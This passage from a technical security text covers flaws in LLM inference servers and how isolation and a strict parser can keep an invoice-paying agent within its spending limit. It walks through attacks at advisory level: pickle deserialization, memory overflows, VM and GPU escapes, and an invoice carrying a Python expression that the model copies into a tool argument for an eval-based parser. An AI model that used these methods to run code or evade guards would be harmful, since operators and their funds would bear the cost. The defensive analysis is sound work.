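Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who can corrupt the memory doesn't know where anything is. When vLLM received an invalid image, it sent the client the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. According to NVD, the leak reduced the number of addresses an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about 8.

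The memory error was in a video decoder that comes with OpenCV, an image-processing library. Video formats often store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so the colour buffer can be a quarter of the size. A crafted file could make the decoder write brightness data into the colour buffer. In an example from OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), the decoder writes 9,600 bytes into a buffer of 2,400. The extra bytes can overwrite an address that the program later calls, and the attacker can use the leaked address to work out what to put there.

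Only servers with a video model were vulnerable. vLLM requires no login by default, and an API key didn't prevent the attack, because one endpoint processed the request before checking the key. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

The attack would have been harder for a supplier who can only send invoices, because the error message goes to the scaffold. The supplier could still have triggered the overflow if the scaffold forwarded videos, but would again have had to guess among 4 billion addresses. If the agent had emailed the server's error text to the supplier to explain why it couldn't read an attachment, the supplier would have had the missing address. The scaffold should therefore use its own fixed message when an attachment can't be read.

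vLLM's first repair of the leak was incomplete. It removed addresses from error messages in one central place, but several endpoints built their own error responses and bypassed it. One of them accepted requests in the format of Anthropic's API. NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail* lists version 0.23.1rc0, from June 2026, as the first with a complete repair. The leak doesn't run code by itself, but it makes any other memory error in the server easier to exploit.

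A client can also send prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes from tokens, in place of text. vLLM accepted these as a serialized PyTorch tensor. It loaded the tensor in weights-only mode and checked that it held an allowed type of number, according to GCVE's *GHSA-MRW7-HF4F-83PF* (2025). Neither precaution prevented the vulnerability CVE-2025-62164. The tensor could be sparse, storing only some entries, each with its position. A sparse tensor of 1,000 entries could contain a value for position 5,000. Since version 2.8, PyTorch hasn't checked these positions by default, so vLLM wrote the value outside the buffer when it expanded the tensor to full size.

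In this case the restricted loader worked as designed and called no forbidden function. It does not guarantee that the loaded object is valid, and the damage came from the next operation on that object. GCVE lists vLLM 0.11.1 as the fixed version, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*, this version only turned the feature off by default. Servers with the feature on remained vulnerable until 0.13.0.

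llama.cpp's server has a setting for how many old tokens to discard when a conversation fills the available space. The server didn't reject negative values, and OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) records that this led to an out-of-bounds write, which can corrupt memory.

| Part of the request | Who chooses it for the invoice agent | Flaw | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, and images for the address leak | Supplier, if the scaffold forwards attachments | CVE-2026-22778 | vLLM 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 |
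| Prompt embeddings | Scaffold | CVE-2025-62164 and CVE-2026-56340 | vLLM 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.13.0 |
| Number of tokens to discard | Scaffold | CVE-2026-21869 | llama.cpp up to commit 55d4206c8 |

The second column is correct only if the scaffold builds its requests with a JSON library. If it inserted the invoice into the JSON without escaping it, a quotation mark in the invoice could end the prompt early, and the text after it could set other fields. Anyone else who can reach the server can set every field directly.

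### Pickle between a server's own processes

Workers and schedulers written in Python often need to exchange Python objects, and pickle is the easiest way to send them. A pickled message, like a pickled weight file, can run code in the process that reads it. This is tolerable if only the server's own processes can send messages. But many servers use the ZeroMQ messaging library without authentication, so any program that can connect to the server's port can send it a pickled message.

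The security company Oligo found this pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in several inference servers. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* traces its spread to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. A fix in vLLM doesn't carry over to the copies, so a company can't infer from it that SGLang is safe.

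| Server | Date | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a keyed checksum to each message |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data-only format |

NVIDIA's checksum stops a sender who doesn't have the key, but the receiver still unpickles every message with a valid checksum. An attacker who takes over one worker can probably use that worker's key to run code in the others. Replacing pickle also prevents this attack.

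Oligo Security called SGLang's fixes incomplete and listed Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve as unpatched. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, but could link only some of them to inference servers. CERT/CC later recorded two pickle flaws in SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, which version 0.5.10 fixed. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) described another SGLang component that unpickled messages from a network port without requiring a login.

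LMCache, which stores and shares the cache for servers such as vLLM, used the data-only format MessagePack for its messages, but one extension type contained pickled data. The server unpickled this data while reading the message's arguments, before checking the message's type, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). An attacker could run code with one message, and in the official container images that code ran as root, the account with full control of the container.

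OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a threat database entry from October 16, lists version 0.5.6 as the fix for this flaw, CVE-2026-105192. The article had reported on October 7 that no fix existed. Version 0.5.6 accepts only data types on an approved list, and its containers no longer run as root.

LightLLM has had the flaw at least twice. In versions up to 1.1.0, the machine that coordinates prefill and decode unpickled data from anyone who could connect to it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail*. In versions up to 1.2.0, LightLLM's configuration server did the same with the first message from any client. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026), published on September 14, lists no fixed version for the configuration server. Operators can avoid both problems by running LightLLM without these components or by letting only their own machines connect to them.

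### Which address the port listens on

By default, LMCache's port listens only on the local machine, so a remote attacker cannot reach it. But LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, made the port listen on every network interface. Operators who copied the example exposed the port unintentionally. The fixed version of LMCache also changes the example.

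Even an explicit setting may not have the effect an operator expects. One vLLM component took a network address for an internal channel, but the underlying PyTorch code listened on all interfaces and used the address only for outgoing connections. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* reports that PyTorch's maintainers considered this intentional, so vLLM had to add a workaround. The company should check which ports are open on the running machine rather than rely on the configuration file.

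A firewall that blocks incoming connections to internal ports isn't always enough either. LMDeploy, another inference server, can exchange data with a peer whose address comes from a request. An attacker could send the address of their own machine, and LMDeploy would connect to it and unpickle the data it received, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*. The endpoints that accept these requests need no login unless the operator has set API keys. The attack affects only servers that run prefill and decode on separate machines. Blocking outgoing connections to unknown machines would stop it, and the invoice agent's server doesn't need such connections.

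### llama.cpp's worker protocol

llama.cpp can also spread a model over several machines. Its workers, which it calls RPC servers, don't use pickle. They accept binary commands such as "reserve a buffer" or "copy this tensor", and the danger is in how the C++ code checks the addresses in those commands.

CVE-2026-137567 came from a special case in the copy command. If the destination was a tensor with no elements, the worker skipped the check that the destination lay inside a buffer. It still performed the copy, at an address the sender chose, even though an empty tensor has no room for data. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists a crash or code execution as the result.

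In an earlier, similar flaw, the worker skipped all bounds checks for a tensor whose buffer field was 0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*. Build b8492 fixed it. With either flaw, the attacker could also use a protocol command to get the addresses of the worker's buffers, so random memory addresses were no obstacle and the attacker didn't need a leak like the one in vLLM.

Build b12658, released on November 24, 2026, fixes CVE-2026-137567, which affects builds from b11450 onwards. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, notes that this was the third critical flaw in this component in about five weeks. llama.cpp's documentation describes the component as "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. Running llama.cpp on a single machine doesn't require the component, so it is best left off for the invoice agent.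 Updating to b12658 is still worthwhile because it is later than every affected build listed earlier for GGUF files and tokenizers.

### A parser that ran the model's output

Firewalls and private networks restrict who can send requests and internal messages. They don't restrict the model's output, which always passes through the parser.

When a scaffold uses tool calls, it sends the server a list of tools with each prompt, normally with a type for each parameter. The model outputs text, and the parser converts each argument to the right type. The characters `1250` become a number if the parameter is an integer, and stay text if it is a string. Model families write tool calls in different notations, so vLLM has many parsers.

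The parser for Qwen3-Coder, a family of programming models, passed the text of parameters with a missing or unfamiliar type to Python's `eval()`, which runs text as a Python expression and returns the result. This works for values such as `1250` or `[1, 2]`, which is probably why a developer chose it, but an expression can also call functions, including one that runs a shell command.

CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2025-9141), lists three conditions for reaching the call to `eval()`:

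- The operator has turned on automatic tool calls.
- The operator has selected the parser for Qwen3-Coder.
- A parameter has no type, or a type that the parser doesn't recognize.

The flaw was in vLLM 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and version 0.10.1.1 removed it in August 2025. (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) covers the same flaw, so its date of July 2026 doesn't indicate a new one.)

The advisory describes the attacker as an authenticated user who gets the model to pass code as an argument. With an agent, the attacker doesn't need an account. Suppose the invoice agent had a tool called `record_invoice` with two parameters, an integer `amount` and a `note` for which the programmer had forgotten the type. The attack would go as follows:

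1. A supplier writes a Python expression on an invoice, labelled as a reference that must appear in the note.
2. The scaffold, which is the authenticated user, sends the invoice to the server.
3. The model copies the reference into the `note` argument, as a helpful model should.
4. The parser evaluates the argument, and the supplier's expression runs in the server's front end.

The model behaves correctly in this attack, so training it to resist manipulation might not help. Searching invoices for Python code wouldn't reliably help either, because an attacker could describe the expression in words and ask the model to write it out. Giving every parameter a type that the parser recognizes prevents the attack, but the server's safety then depends on the scaffold's tool list. If a programmer gave `amount` the type "euro", the attack would be possible again.

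What the attacker gains depends on where the parser runs. In vLLM it runs in the server, so the attacker can read every prompt that passes through. If the server runs on its own machine and has no bank credentials, the spending limit still holds. Some scaffolds request plain text from the server and parse tool calls themselves. If a scaffold's parser called `eval()`, the supplier's expression would run in the same process as the guard, where it could change `spent` or pay directly.

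### "Any value" includes the one that breaks the parser

The proof of the spending limit replaced the whole model call with `havoc a`. The actual program takes two steps:

```
r := ask_server(p)     // the reply, as text
a := parse(r)          // the amount
```

If the model may return anything, the accurate translation of the first line is `havoc r`. The second line is an assignment, and the rule for assignments given earlier turns the two lines into

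```
for all strings r:   Q with parse(r) in place of a
```

where Q is the condition that must hold afterwards. The proof has already established Q for every integer `a`, so it also holds for `parse(r)`, provided that `parse(r)` is always an integer.

This step uses the assignment rule, which is valid only if evaluating the right-hand side produces a value and does nothing else. The missing premise is:

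```
for all strings r:   parse(r) stops, returns an integer
                     and changes nothing else
```

A parser that calls `eval()` makes this false, because for some `r` it runs code that sets `spent` to 0. One such string invalidates the proof, since the proof has to hold "for all strings r".

The two halves of the value-only assumption are therefore linked, because allowing the model more possible replies gives the parser more inputs to handle without side effects. If the model may return any string, testing the parser only on a well-behaved model's replies is not enough. Assuming that the model returns a well-formed tool call would leave the parser fewer inputs to handle, but nobody can prove this about a model that reads a stranger's invoices.

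The same premise applies to everything else that reads the reply. A scaffold may write it to a log, store it in a database, show it on a web page or save it as part of the conversation. Each of these steps can treat part of the text as an instruction.

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, had a flaw of this kind in how it saved and reloaded data (CVE-2025-68664). It marks its own saved objects with the reserved key `lc`, but its saving functions didn't escape that key in ordinary data, which could include fields of a model's reply. When a program later reloaded such data, LangChain rebuilt it as one of its own objects, which could expose secrets from environment variables. Verdi's server had the same flaw on a smaller scale because it didn't escape line breaks in a client's data.

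### Values nobody expected

In CVE-2026-54234, vLLM's sampler could return V for a model with V tokens in its vocabulary, although the tokens are numbered from 0 to V − 1. Even a careful description of the sampler's possible outputs can omit such a value, because a programmer may assume that the sampler always returns a token's number.

The fault was in vLLM's speculative decoding, in which a sampler picks a replacement when the large model rejects a token guessed by the smaller drafting model. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54234* gives the example of a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, numbered 0 to 151,935. The sampler could return 151,936, which vLLM converted to −1 and passed back to the drafting model as a token. Because −1 is not a valid token number, a check in the GPU code failed and stopped the worker.

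The crash ended all other requests on that worker, and the service stayed down until the worker restarted. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234 Detail* notes that a remote client could cause it through two ordinary endpoints, one to generate text and one to cancel a request. Version 0.24.0 fixed the flaw. (Version 0.30.0, from September 2026, is later than every affected vLLM version mentioned so far. According to The Hacker News, it also fixed another crash, which a malformed cache setting could cause on servers that use LMCache.)

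The spending limit still holds under this fault because it doesn't depend on token numbers. The reply never arrives, so the scaffold times out and uses 0 in its place. But a proof that the server never crashes would be wrong if it assumed that every token number lies between 0 and V − 1, and so would a proof about a scaffold that received token numbers and used them as table indices. It is safer for the proof to allow any value the data type can hold, including −1 and V, and for the program to check the range.

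Amounts of money have a similar trap. The invoice proof uses whole numbers, but many programs store amounts as floating-point numbers, which include NaN. Python's JSON decoder accepts NaN by default. Every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so the guard shown at the start refuses it. Suppose the programmer had written the guard the other way round:

```
if amount <= 0 or spent + amount > LIMIT:
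    refuse(invoice)
else:
    pay(invoice.supplier, amount)
    spent = spent + amount
```

The two guards are equivalent for whole numbers, so this one would have passed a proof over whole numbers. For NaN, however, both comparisons are false, and this guard lets the payment proceed. The bank will presumably reject a payment of NaN euros. But if the scaffold carries on, `spent` is now NaN, and `spent + amount > LIMIT` is false for every later invoice, so the agent has no limit for the rest of the month.

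### A safe parser for the amount

A parser that fits the proof has to meet four requirements:

- It gives a result for every input, including an empty reply, a missing one and bytes that aren't text. An explicit refusal counts as a result.
- It never evaluates any part of the input, and never uses it to look up a function, class or module.
- It checks the length before doing anything else, so a long reply can't exhaust memory or time.
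- Its results stay within a stated range of the data type that the proof uses.

For the invoice agent, the company can ask the model for the amount as digits only. The parser then needs a few lines:

```
def parse_amount(reply):
    if type(reply) is not str or not 1 <= len(reply) <= 5:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for c in reply:
        if c not in "0123456789":
            return 0
        total = 10 * total + "0123456789".index(c)
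    return total
```

Five digits are enough because the limit of 10,000 has five. The loop runs at most five times, and after k digits `total` is at most 10^k − 1. This holds at the start, when `total` and the bound are both 0. Adding a digit gives at most 10 × (10^k − 1) + 9, which equals 10^(k+1) − 1. The result is therefore a whole number from 0 to 99,999, and the guard checks whether it is within the budget. The function changes no variable outside itself.

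The type check matters because a server may return no value in the text field, for instance when the model has made a tool call, and a hostile server may return a list. Without the check, taking the length of a missing value would raise an error. A list could be worse, because Python's substring test also accepts strings longer than one character, so a list containing `12` would pass the digit test and give the amount 1.

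Python's built-in conversions are less predictable:

| Reply | `parse_amount` | Python's `float` |
|---|---|---|
| `1250` | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| `-5000` | 0 | −5,000 |
| `nan` | 0 | NaN |
| `1e300` | 0 | A 1 with 300 zeros |
| `1.250` | 0 | 1.25 |
| `1,250` | 0 | Error |
| Empty | 0 | Error |
| A million nines | 0 | Infinity |
| A Python expression that calls a function | 0 | Error |

`int` avoids NaN and infinity, but it accepts underscores, surrounding spaces and digits from other scripts. None of these would break the limit, though the reviewer has to consider more cases. Python's `isdigit` method is a common precaution, but it accepts a superscript 2, which `int` then rejects with an error.

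The strict parser will reject some honest replies, such as `1250` followed by a line break. A rejection may delay a payment but won't cause an overspend, and the scaffold can pass rejected invoices to an employee. If the parser rejects too many honest replies, it can remove a limited number of spaces and line breaks before checking the reply. It shouldn't interpret `1.250`, which means 1,250 in Germany and one and a quarter in Britain. For invoices with cents, the company can ask for the amount in cents and allow seven digits.

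Many servers can also restrict the sampler with a grammar, so that the model produces only digits. This reduces the number of refused replies, but the parser still has to handle every input because a compromised server can ignore the grammar. Grammar support also adds code that can fail. Faisal reports a flaw in llama.cpp's server, fixed in build b12604, that let anyone who could reach the server hang it and exhaust its memory through a grammar.

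An agent that needs tool calls can apply the same requirements to each part of a call. The parser reads the call as plain data, with limits on its length and on how deeply its lists can nest. It compares the tool's name with a fixed table written by the programmer and rejects any name not in the table. It never looks up a Python function by that name, because the model could then select any function in the module, including `pay`. Each argument gets its own small parser like `parse_amount`, and the scaffold stops with an error at startup if a parameter in the tool list has no type. The invoice agent needs only one number per invoice, so the company can leave tool calls off and remove the server's tool-call parser from the path.

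## Put the model software behind an isolation boundary

Installing the latest version of an inference server removes reported flaws, but a proof also has to cover undiscovered ones. A company can't vouch for every line of vLLM or llama.cpp, but it can claim that the code runs behind an isolation boundary, which is a process, virtual machine or machine border that limits what code on one side can do to the other. If the boundary is good, no instructions run by the model software, including an attacker's, can reach anything the guard depends on.

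### Any bytes or none

The invoice agent's boundary has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it protects |
|---|---|
| The server shares no memory with the scaffold and can't write to any file the scaffold reads | `spent`, `LIMIT`, the guard's code and the saved record of payments |
| The server holds no payment credentials | The authority to order a payment |
| The server has no network route to the bank, or to any program that pays on request | The money in the account |
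| The scaffold reads replies with a parser that is safe for every input | The scaffold's own process |
| The scaffold limits the size of each reply and the total time it may take | The scaffold's ability to go on to the next invoice |

The conditions on credentials and network routes overlap on purpose. A server without the bank key might find a copy in a prompt or a log, but it can't use the key without a route to the bank. And some internal payment programs accept any request from the company's own network, so a server with a route to one of them might not need a key.

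The time limit has to cover the whole exchange. Many HTTP libraries apply their timeout to each read, so a hostile server could send one byte every ten seconds and never trigger a 30-second timeout.

To use these conditions in the proof, divide everything that can change into two parts, G for the guard's side and M for the model software's side:

```
G:   spent, LIMIT, paid, the guard's code, the bank key
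M:   everything on the server's side of the boundary

procedure ask_server(p) returns (r)
    modifies M
    ensures  r = none, or r is a string of at most 65,536 bytes
```

A verifier translates this call as `havoc M, r`. The invariant, `paid = spent` and `spent ≤ limit`, doesn't depend on M, so giving M an arbitrary value doesn't affect it. The scaffold treats `none` as an amount of 0. The verifier still has to prove the formula from the discussion of parsers, that the invariant still holds after `parse(r)` for every `r`.

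The new premise is therefore "any bytes or none". It holds for any server code, since every program satisfies `modifies M` if the boundary works. The frame condition is now a claim about the boundary instead of about hundreds of thousands of lines of model software.

*VMSL* (Liu, Stepanenko and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem of this kind for virtual machines. It models a large part of FF-A, Arm's interface through which virtual machines ask the hypervisor (the program that runs them and keeps them apart) to share memory pages. The machine-checked proof establishes robust safety for a virtual machine that runs known code, whatever code the others run. The model treats a request to the hypervisor as a single step of an idealised machine, so the theorem supports the design of the interface, but a company that relies on a real hypervisor still has to trust that the hypervisor's code follows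 that design.

### Attacks through the channel

Separating the scaffold's memory from the model software's doesn't help if the scaffold then carries out any request from the model software. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu et al., 2022) gives the example of ImageMagick, an image program that uses the library libghostscript. Because the library has a long record of serious flaws, an existing tool moves it into a separate process. But ImageMagick still gives the library a callback, a function it can call to pass on a message. The library supplies both the message's length and the address the callback copies it to, so a compromised library can write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory despite the separation.

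The testing tool ConfFuzz simulates a malicious component by altering the data that crosses a boundary while the program runs. It found 629 potential vulnerabilities in 25 applications with 36 interfaces, though it found none in a few of the interfaces. Many of these programs don't currently separate the parts tested, so the count shows what would happen if someone added a boundary there without redesigning the interface. The number of functions in an interface didn't predict how many flaws it had. The complexity of the objects that crossed it mattered more. These results favour a channel that carries a flat string of bytes, with no pointers, callbacks or shared objects.

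Shared memory is tempting because it saves copying, but it allows an attack between a check and a payment. Suppose the agent has spent 9,800 euros and the server puts its reply in memory that both sides can access:

| Step | Amount in shared memory |
|---|---|
| The guard reads the amount and checks that 9,800 + 100 ≤ 10,000 | 100 |
| A thread in the server overwrites the amount | 900 |
| The payment function reads the amount again and pays it | 900 |

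The account has now paid 10,700 euros, although the guard's check was correct. If the scaffold copies the amount into its own memory first and uses only the copy, the attack fails.

Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues made mistakes of this kind when they moved Firefox's image, audio and video libraries into sandboxes (*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, 2020). They noticed many of the mistakes only after building RLBox, a C++ framework that makes the compiler check for them. RLBox marks the type of everything that comes out of a sandbox as "tainted". The program may copy tainted numbers or calculate with them, but the results stay tainted, and the compiler rejects code that branches on a tainted value. To remove the mark, a programmer has to write a validator, a short function that checks the value. If the value is in shared memory, RLBox copies it before the check.

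Six libraries needed 35 different validators of a few lines each. Narayan and colleagues found writing them the hardest part of the work, because the programmer has to know which values are legitimate. RLBox can't check whether a validator is correct, and it has an escape function that removes the mark without validating the value. The invoice agent needs only one validator, the digit parser described earlier.

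### What each boundary removes and adds

Every boundary takes some software out of the TCB and puts some in. The client library and the reply parser stay in the TCB in every row of this table:

| Boundary | What it removes from the TCB | What the company has to trust in its place |
|---|---|---|
| In-process sandbox | The sandboxed library | The sandbox's compiler and runtime, and every validator |
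| Separate process under its own account | All model software in that process | The operating system's kernel, file permissions and the GPU driver |
| Container | The same software | The same kernel and driver, the container runtime and its GPU setup tools |
| Virtual machine | Also the kernel and GPU driver inside the virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware that confines the GPU |
| Separate machine | Also the hypervisor | The network rules and whoever administers both machines |
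| Hosted API | Also the company's own model server | Nothing new for the spending limit, but the provider for confidentiality |

Speed is a good reason to choose an in-process sandbox for a browser but not for an agent. Narayan and colleagues found that an empty function call took 0.02 microseconds normally, 0.22 into an in-process sandbox, and 7.4 into a separate process that used the operating system's usual way of waiting. Busy waiting cut the last figure to 0.47 but occupied a processor core. A browser makes such calls constantly while it decodes an image. Even after tuning, pages loaded 13% more slowly with separate processes, compared with 3% for in-process sandboxes, though separate processes used less extra memory (18% against 25%). The invoice agent makes only one call per invoice. If the model takes a second to answer, 7.4 microseconds adds less than 0.001% to the wait.

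An in-process sandbox also relies on a compiler to insert the right checks. On April 9, 2026, the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly engine, published 12 security advisories, two of them for critical sandbox escapes. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the team found 11 of the 12 flaws during a three-week search using language models. The escapes don't contradict the proof by Rao and colleagues, because the proof leaves the engine in the TCB.

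One of the two escapes came from an error in the rules that Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, uses to translate memory accesses for 64-bit Arm processors. Researchers had formally verified those rules, but changes in version 32.0.0 introduced the error, and nobody had updated the formal model to include them. Once the team updated the model, the verification found the same bug. The invoice proof could likewise become outdated if the company changed the guard without running the verifier again.

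In-process sandboxes suit small libraries that only calculate, such as a tokenizer the scaffold uses to count tokens. An inference server needs to use the GPU driver, access files and run several processes, and a sandbox that allowed all of this would block little.

### Containers share a kernel

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, users and the network, but its programs call the same kernel as everything else on the machine. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) shows the risk of sharing a kernel. The Copy Fail flaw in Linux (CVE-2026-31431) lets an unprivileged program change the kernel's cached copy of any file it can read, four bytes at a time, without changing the file on disk.

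Containers are built in layers, and two containers that use the same layer normally share one cached copy of its files. In Im's demonstration, an attacker controls an ordinary container based on a standard Python image. A security-hardened payments program runs in another container on the same machine, and its image includes the same Python layer. The attacker changes a Python module in the cache, and the payments program runs the changed code when it next imports the module. A scanner that compares the files on disk with their recorded hashes does not detect the change.

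If an invoice agent's scaffold and model server ran in two such containers, the server could likewise change the guard's code, even though it couldn't modify the scaffold's files through ordinary writes. The flaw affects kernels from 2017 until the 2026 fix. Im recommends virtual machines, or sandboxes with their own kernel, wherever one tenant must not affect another, since these don't share the cache.

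### GPU access widens the boundary

A model server needs the GPU, and the software that connects a container to a GPU has privileges that the container lacks. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a privileged setup program on the host. That program inherited environment variables from the container's image, and one such variable tells Linux to load an extra library into any program that starts. An image could therefore set that variable to a library of its own, and the setup program would run the library's code with full control of the host.

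The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and 1.17.8 fixes it. The attack has to be in the container image, so an attacker who took over a running server through a malicious weight file or invoice couldn't use the flaw directly. The flaw matters to a company that runs a model publisher's ready-made image and relies on the container to make that safe. Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit a year earlier and advises against using containers as the only barrier.

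The GPU's own memory offers another way out. Reading certain rows of a memory chip very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used it to get from an ordinary GPU program to control of the host:

1. The program arranges its memory so that the driver places a page table, which records what memory the program may use, where the attacker knows a bit will flip.
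2. A flipped bit makes one of the program's addresses point to another page table.
3. The program edits that table and can then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data.
4. It makes the GPU change data that the driver keeps in main memory. The driver trusts this data and writes outside its own buffers in the Linux kernel, which gives the attacker full control.

A computer's IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory a device can access. It doesn't stop this attack, because the GPU writes only where the driver allows it to.

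The demonstration used an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction turned off. Two cloud providers offered this card or the related A4000 with error correction off by default, probably because it can reduce speed by up to 10% and usable memory by 6%. NVIDIA recommended turning it on. Four months later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got past error correction on the same card. The correction code repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three can look like a different error, which the code then "repairs" wrongly. Even when the code detects two flipped bits, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can use the corrupted data.

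These attacks concern cards with GDDR6 memory. According to *GPUBreach*, nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on HBM, the memory used in most large server GPUs. For a workstation card, though, a separate account or a container is a weak boundary, because code that has taken over the inference server can start GPU programs at any time.

### Virtual machines

When a virtual machine has a GPU to itself, the GPU's driver also runs inside the virtual machine. The *GPUBreach* attack would then probably give the attacker control of the virtual machine instead of the host, because it would corrupt the virtual machine's own kernel. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who controls the virtual machine is also closer to attacking the host.

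In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published three ways to escape from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. One of them, Januscape, relied on a bug that had been in the code for 16 years, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026). The latest, described in Kim's *Zapscape*, affects kernels from July 2020 to July 2026. Its two main conditions are that the attacker controls the kernel inside the virtual machine and that the host allows nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run further virtual machines. An attacker who took over a server running as an ordinary user wouldn't control the kernel at first, but could use a flaw such as Copy Fail to get that control. An inference server has no use for nested virtualization, so the company should turn it off.

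The hypervisor can also weaken a host that runs no virtual machines. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and similar systems, every user can open the device that starts virtual machines. Kim points out that an ordinary program on such a host can use the same bug to gain full control of it. A company that isolates its server only by running it under a separate account should restrict access to this device.

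A separate physical machine avoids all of these escapes because the two sides share no kernel, hypervisor or GPU. For a company with a spare computer, this setup is also easier to explain to a reviewer.

### Where to parse the model's output

A flaw in the tool-call parser, like the `eval()` call in vLLM, exposes the prompts if the parser runs in the server, and the guard if it runs in the scaffold. The company can also put the parser on a third host, where an attacker who takes over the parser can reach only the replies sent there. This host needs no weights, GPU or credentials, and can delete its state after each reply. Narayan and colleagues did something similar for media files in Firefox, giving each website's content its own sandbox so a malicious image from one site couldn't affect another site's images. If the company starts a new parsing process for each invoice, a supplier who takes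 over the parser will see only the reply to their own invoice.

The guard still has to parse what the parsing host sends. That host may be compromised, so the guard needs a small parser for their shared format that can handle any bytes safely. The extra host is worthwhile if the agent uses complicated tool calls, or if the weights and other users' prompts are valuable. The invoice agent asks for at most five digits, and can parse them in the scaffold with a few verified lines of code.

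### The invoice agent in three deployments

In the simplest deployment, the scaffold loads a pickle file from a public hub into its own process and runs the model there.

| Treatment | Parts |
|---|---|
| Abstracted | The model's arithmetic |
| Isolated | Nothing |
| Verified | The guard and the amount parser |
| Trusted | The pickle file, every library it can call, PyTorch, the tokenizer, the template engine, the GPU driver, Python, the operating system, the bank's client library and the saved spending record |

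The company can claim this much:

```
IF    loading the file changes nothing the guard uses, makes no
      payment and leaves no code behind that does either later,
and   the same is true of every later call to the model software,
and   the other trusted parts work correctly,
THEN  no more than 10,000 euros leaves the account in a month.
```

The theorem is true, but its first two conditions repeat the value-only assumption, the first for a stranger's file and the second for a very large amount of code. Weights-only mode would replace the first condition with the four assumptions about restricted loaders, but it would not change the second, so a bug in the tokenizer could still break the limit.

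For the next deployment, the company runs the server and the scaffold in separate virtual machines on the same computer. The server's virtual machine has the GPU to itself, a read-only disk with the model files, no shared folders and no nested virtualization. The network rules allow the scaffold to connect to one port on the server and prevent the server from opening any connections.

| Treatment | Parts |
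|---|---|
| Abstracted | The server's response, as any bytes or none |
| Isolated | The weight reader, configuration reader, tokenizer, template engine, server, GPU kernels and GPU driver |
| Verified | The guard and the amount parser |
| Trusted | The hypervisor and its host, the hardware that confines the GPU, the network rules, the HTTP client library, Python, the scaffold's operating system, the bank's client library and the saved spending record |

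```
FOR EVERY program in the server's virtual machine:
IF    the hypervisor, the hardware and the network rules confine it
      to answering connections that the scaffold opens,
and   the HTTP client library turns whatever arrives into bytes or
      an error, and does nothing else,
and   the other trusted parts work correctly,
THEN  no more than 10,000 euros leaves the account in a month.
```

This theorem is much stronger because it holds "for every program", including a pickle file that runs code, a hostile tokenizer file and undiscovered flaws in vLLM. The spending limit would hold even if the company loaded the pickle file without weights-only mode, though that would needlessly expose the prompts to an attacker. An escape such as Zapscape makes the first condition false, so the hypervisor's version should be listed with the theorem.

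In the last deployment, the scaffold sends its prompts to a provider's hosted API.

| Treatment | Parts |
|---|---|
| Abstracted | The provider's response, as any bytes or none |
| Isolated | Everything the provider runs |
| Verified | The guard and the amount parser |
| Trusted | The HTTP and encryption libraries, Python, the scaffold's operating system, the bank's client library and the saved spending record |

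```
FOR EVERY response the network delivers, from the provider or anyone else:
IF    the HTTP and encryption libraries turn it into bytes or an
      error, and do nothing else,
and   the other trusted parts work correctly,
THEN  no more than 10,000 euros leaves the account in a month.
```

This list of trusted parts is the shortest of the three. The theorem doesn't require the provider to be honest or the encryption to keep impostors out, since a forged reply is just another string of bytes. The encryption library only has to be free of bugs that let the other end run code in the scaffold. If the company installs the provider's own client package, that package runs beside the guard and must be trusted too, so a small general-purpose HTTP client is the better choice.

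*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) considers the same kind of deployment but assumes the provider can be trusted. It treats the machine that runs the scaffold as the main point of attack, because operators might fake their agents' decisions. In its system, an outsider can check cryptographically that a reply came from the named provider, and a call typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. The spending limit holds without this check, because the theorem already covers forged replies, but a claim that a particular model had read every invoice would need it. The method doesn't guarantee that a reply arrives, so the scaffold still needs its time limit.

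### What a compromised server can still do

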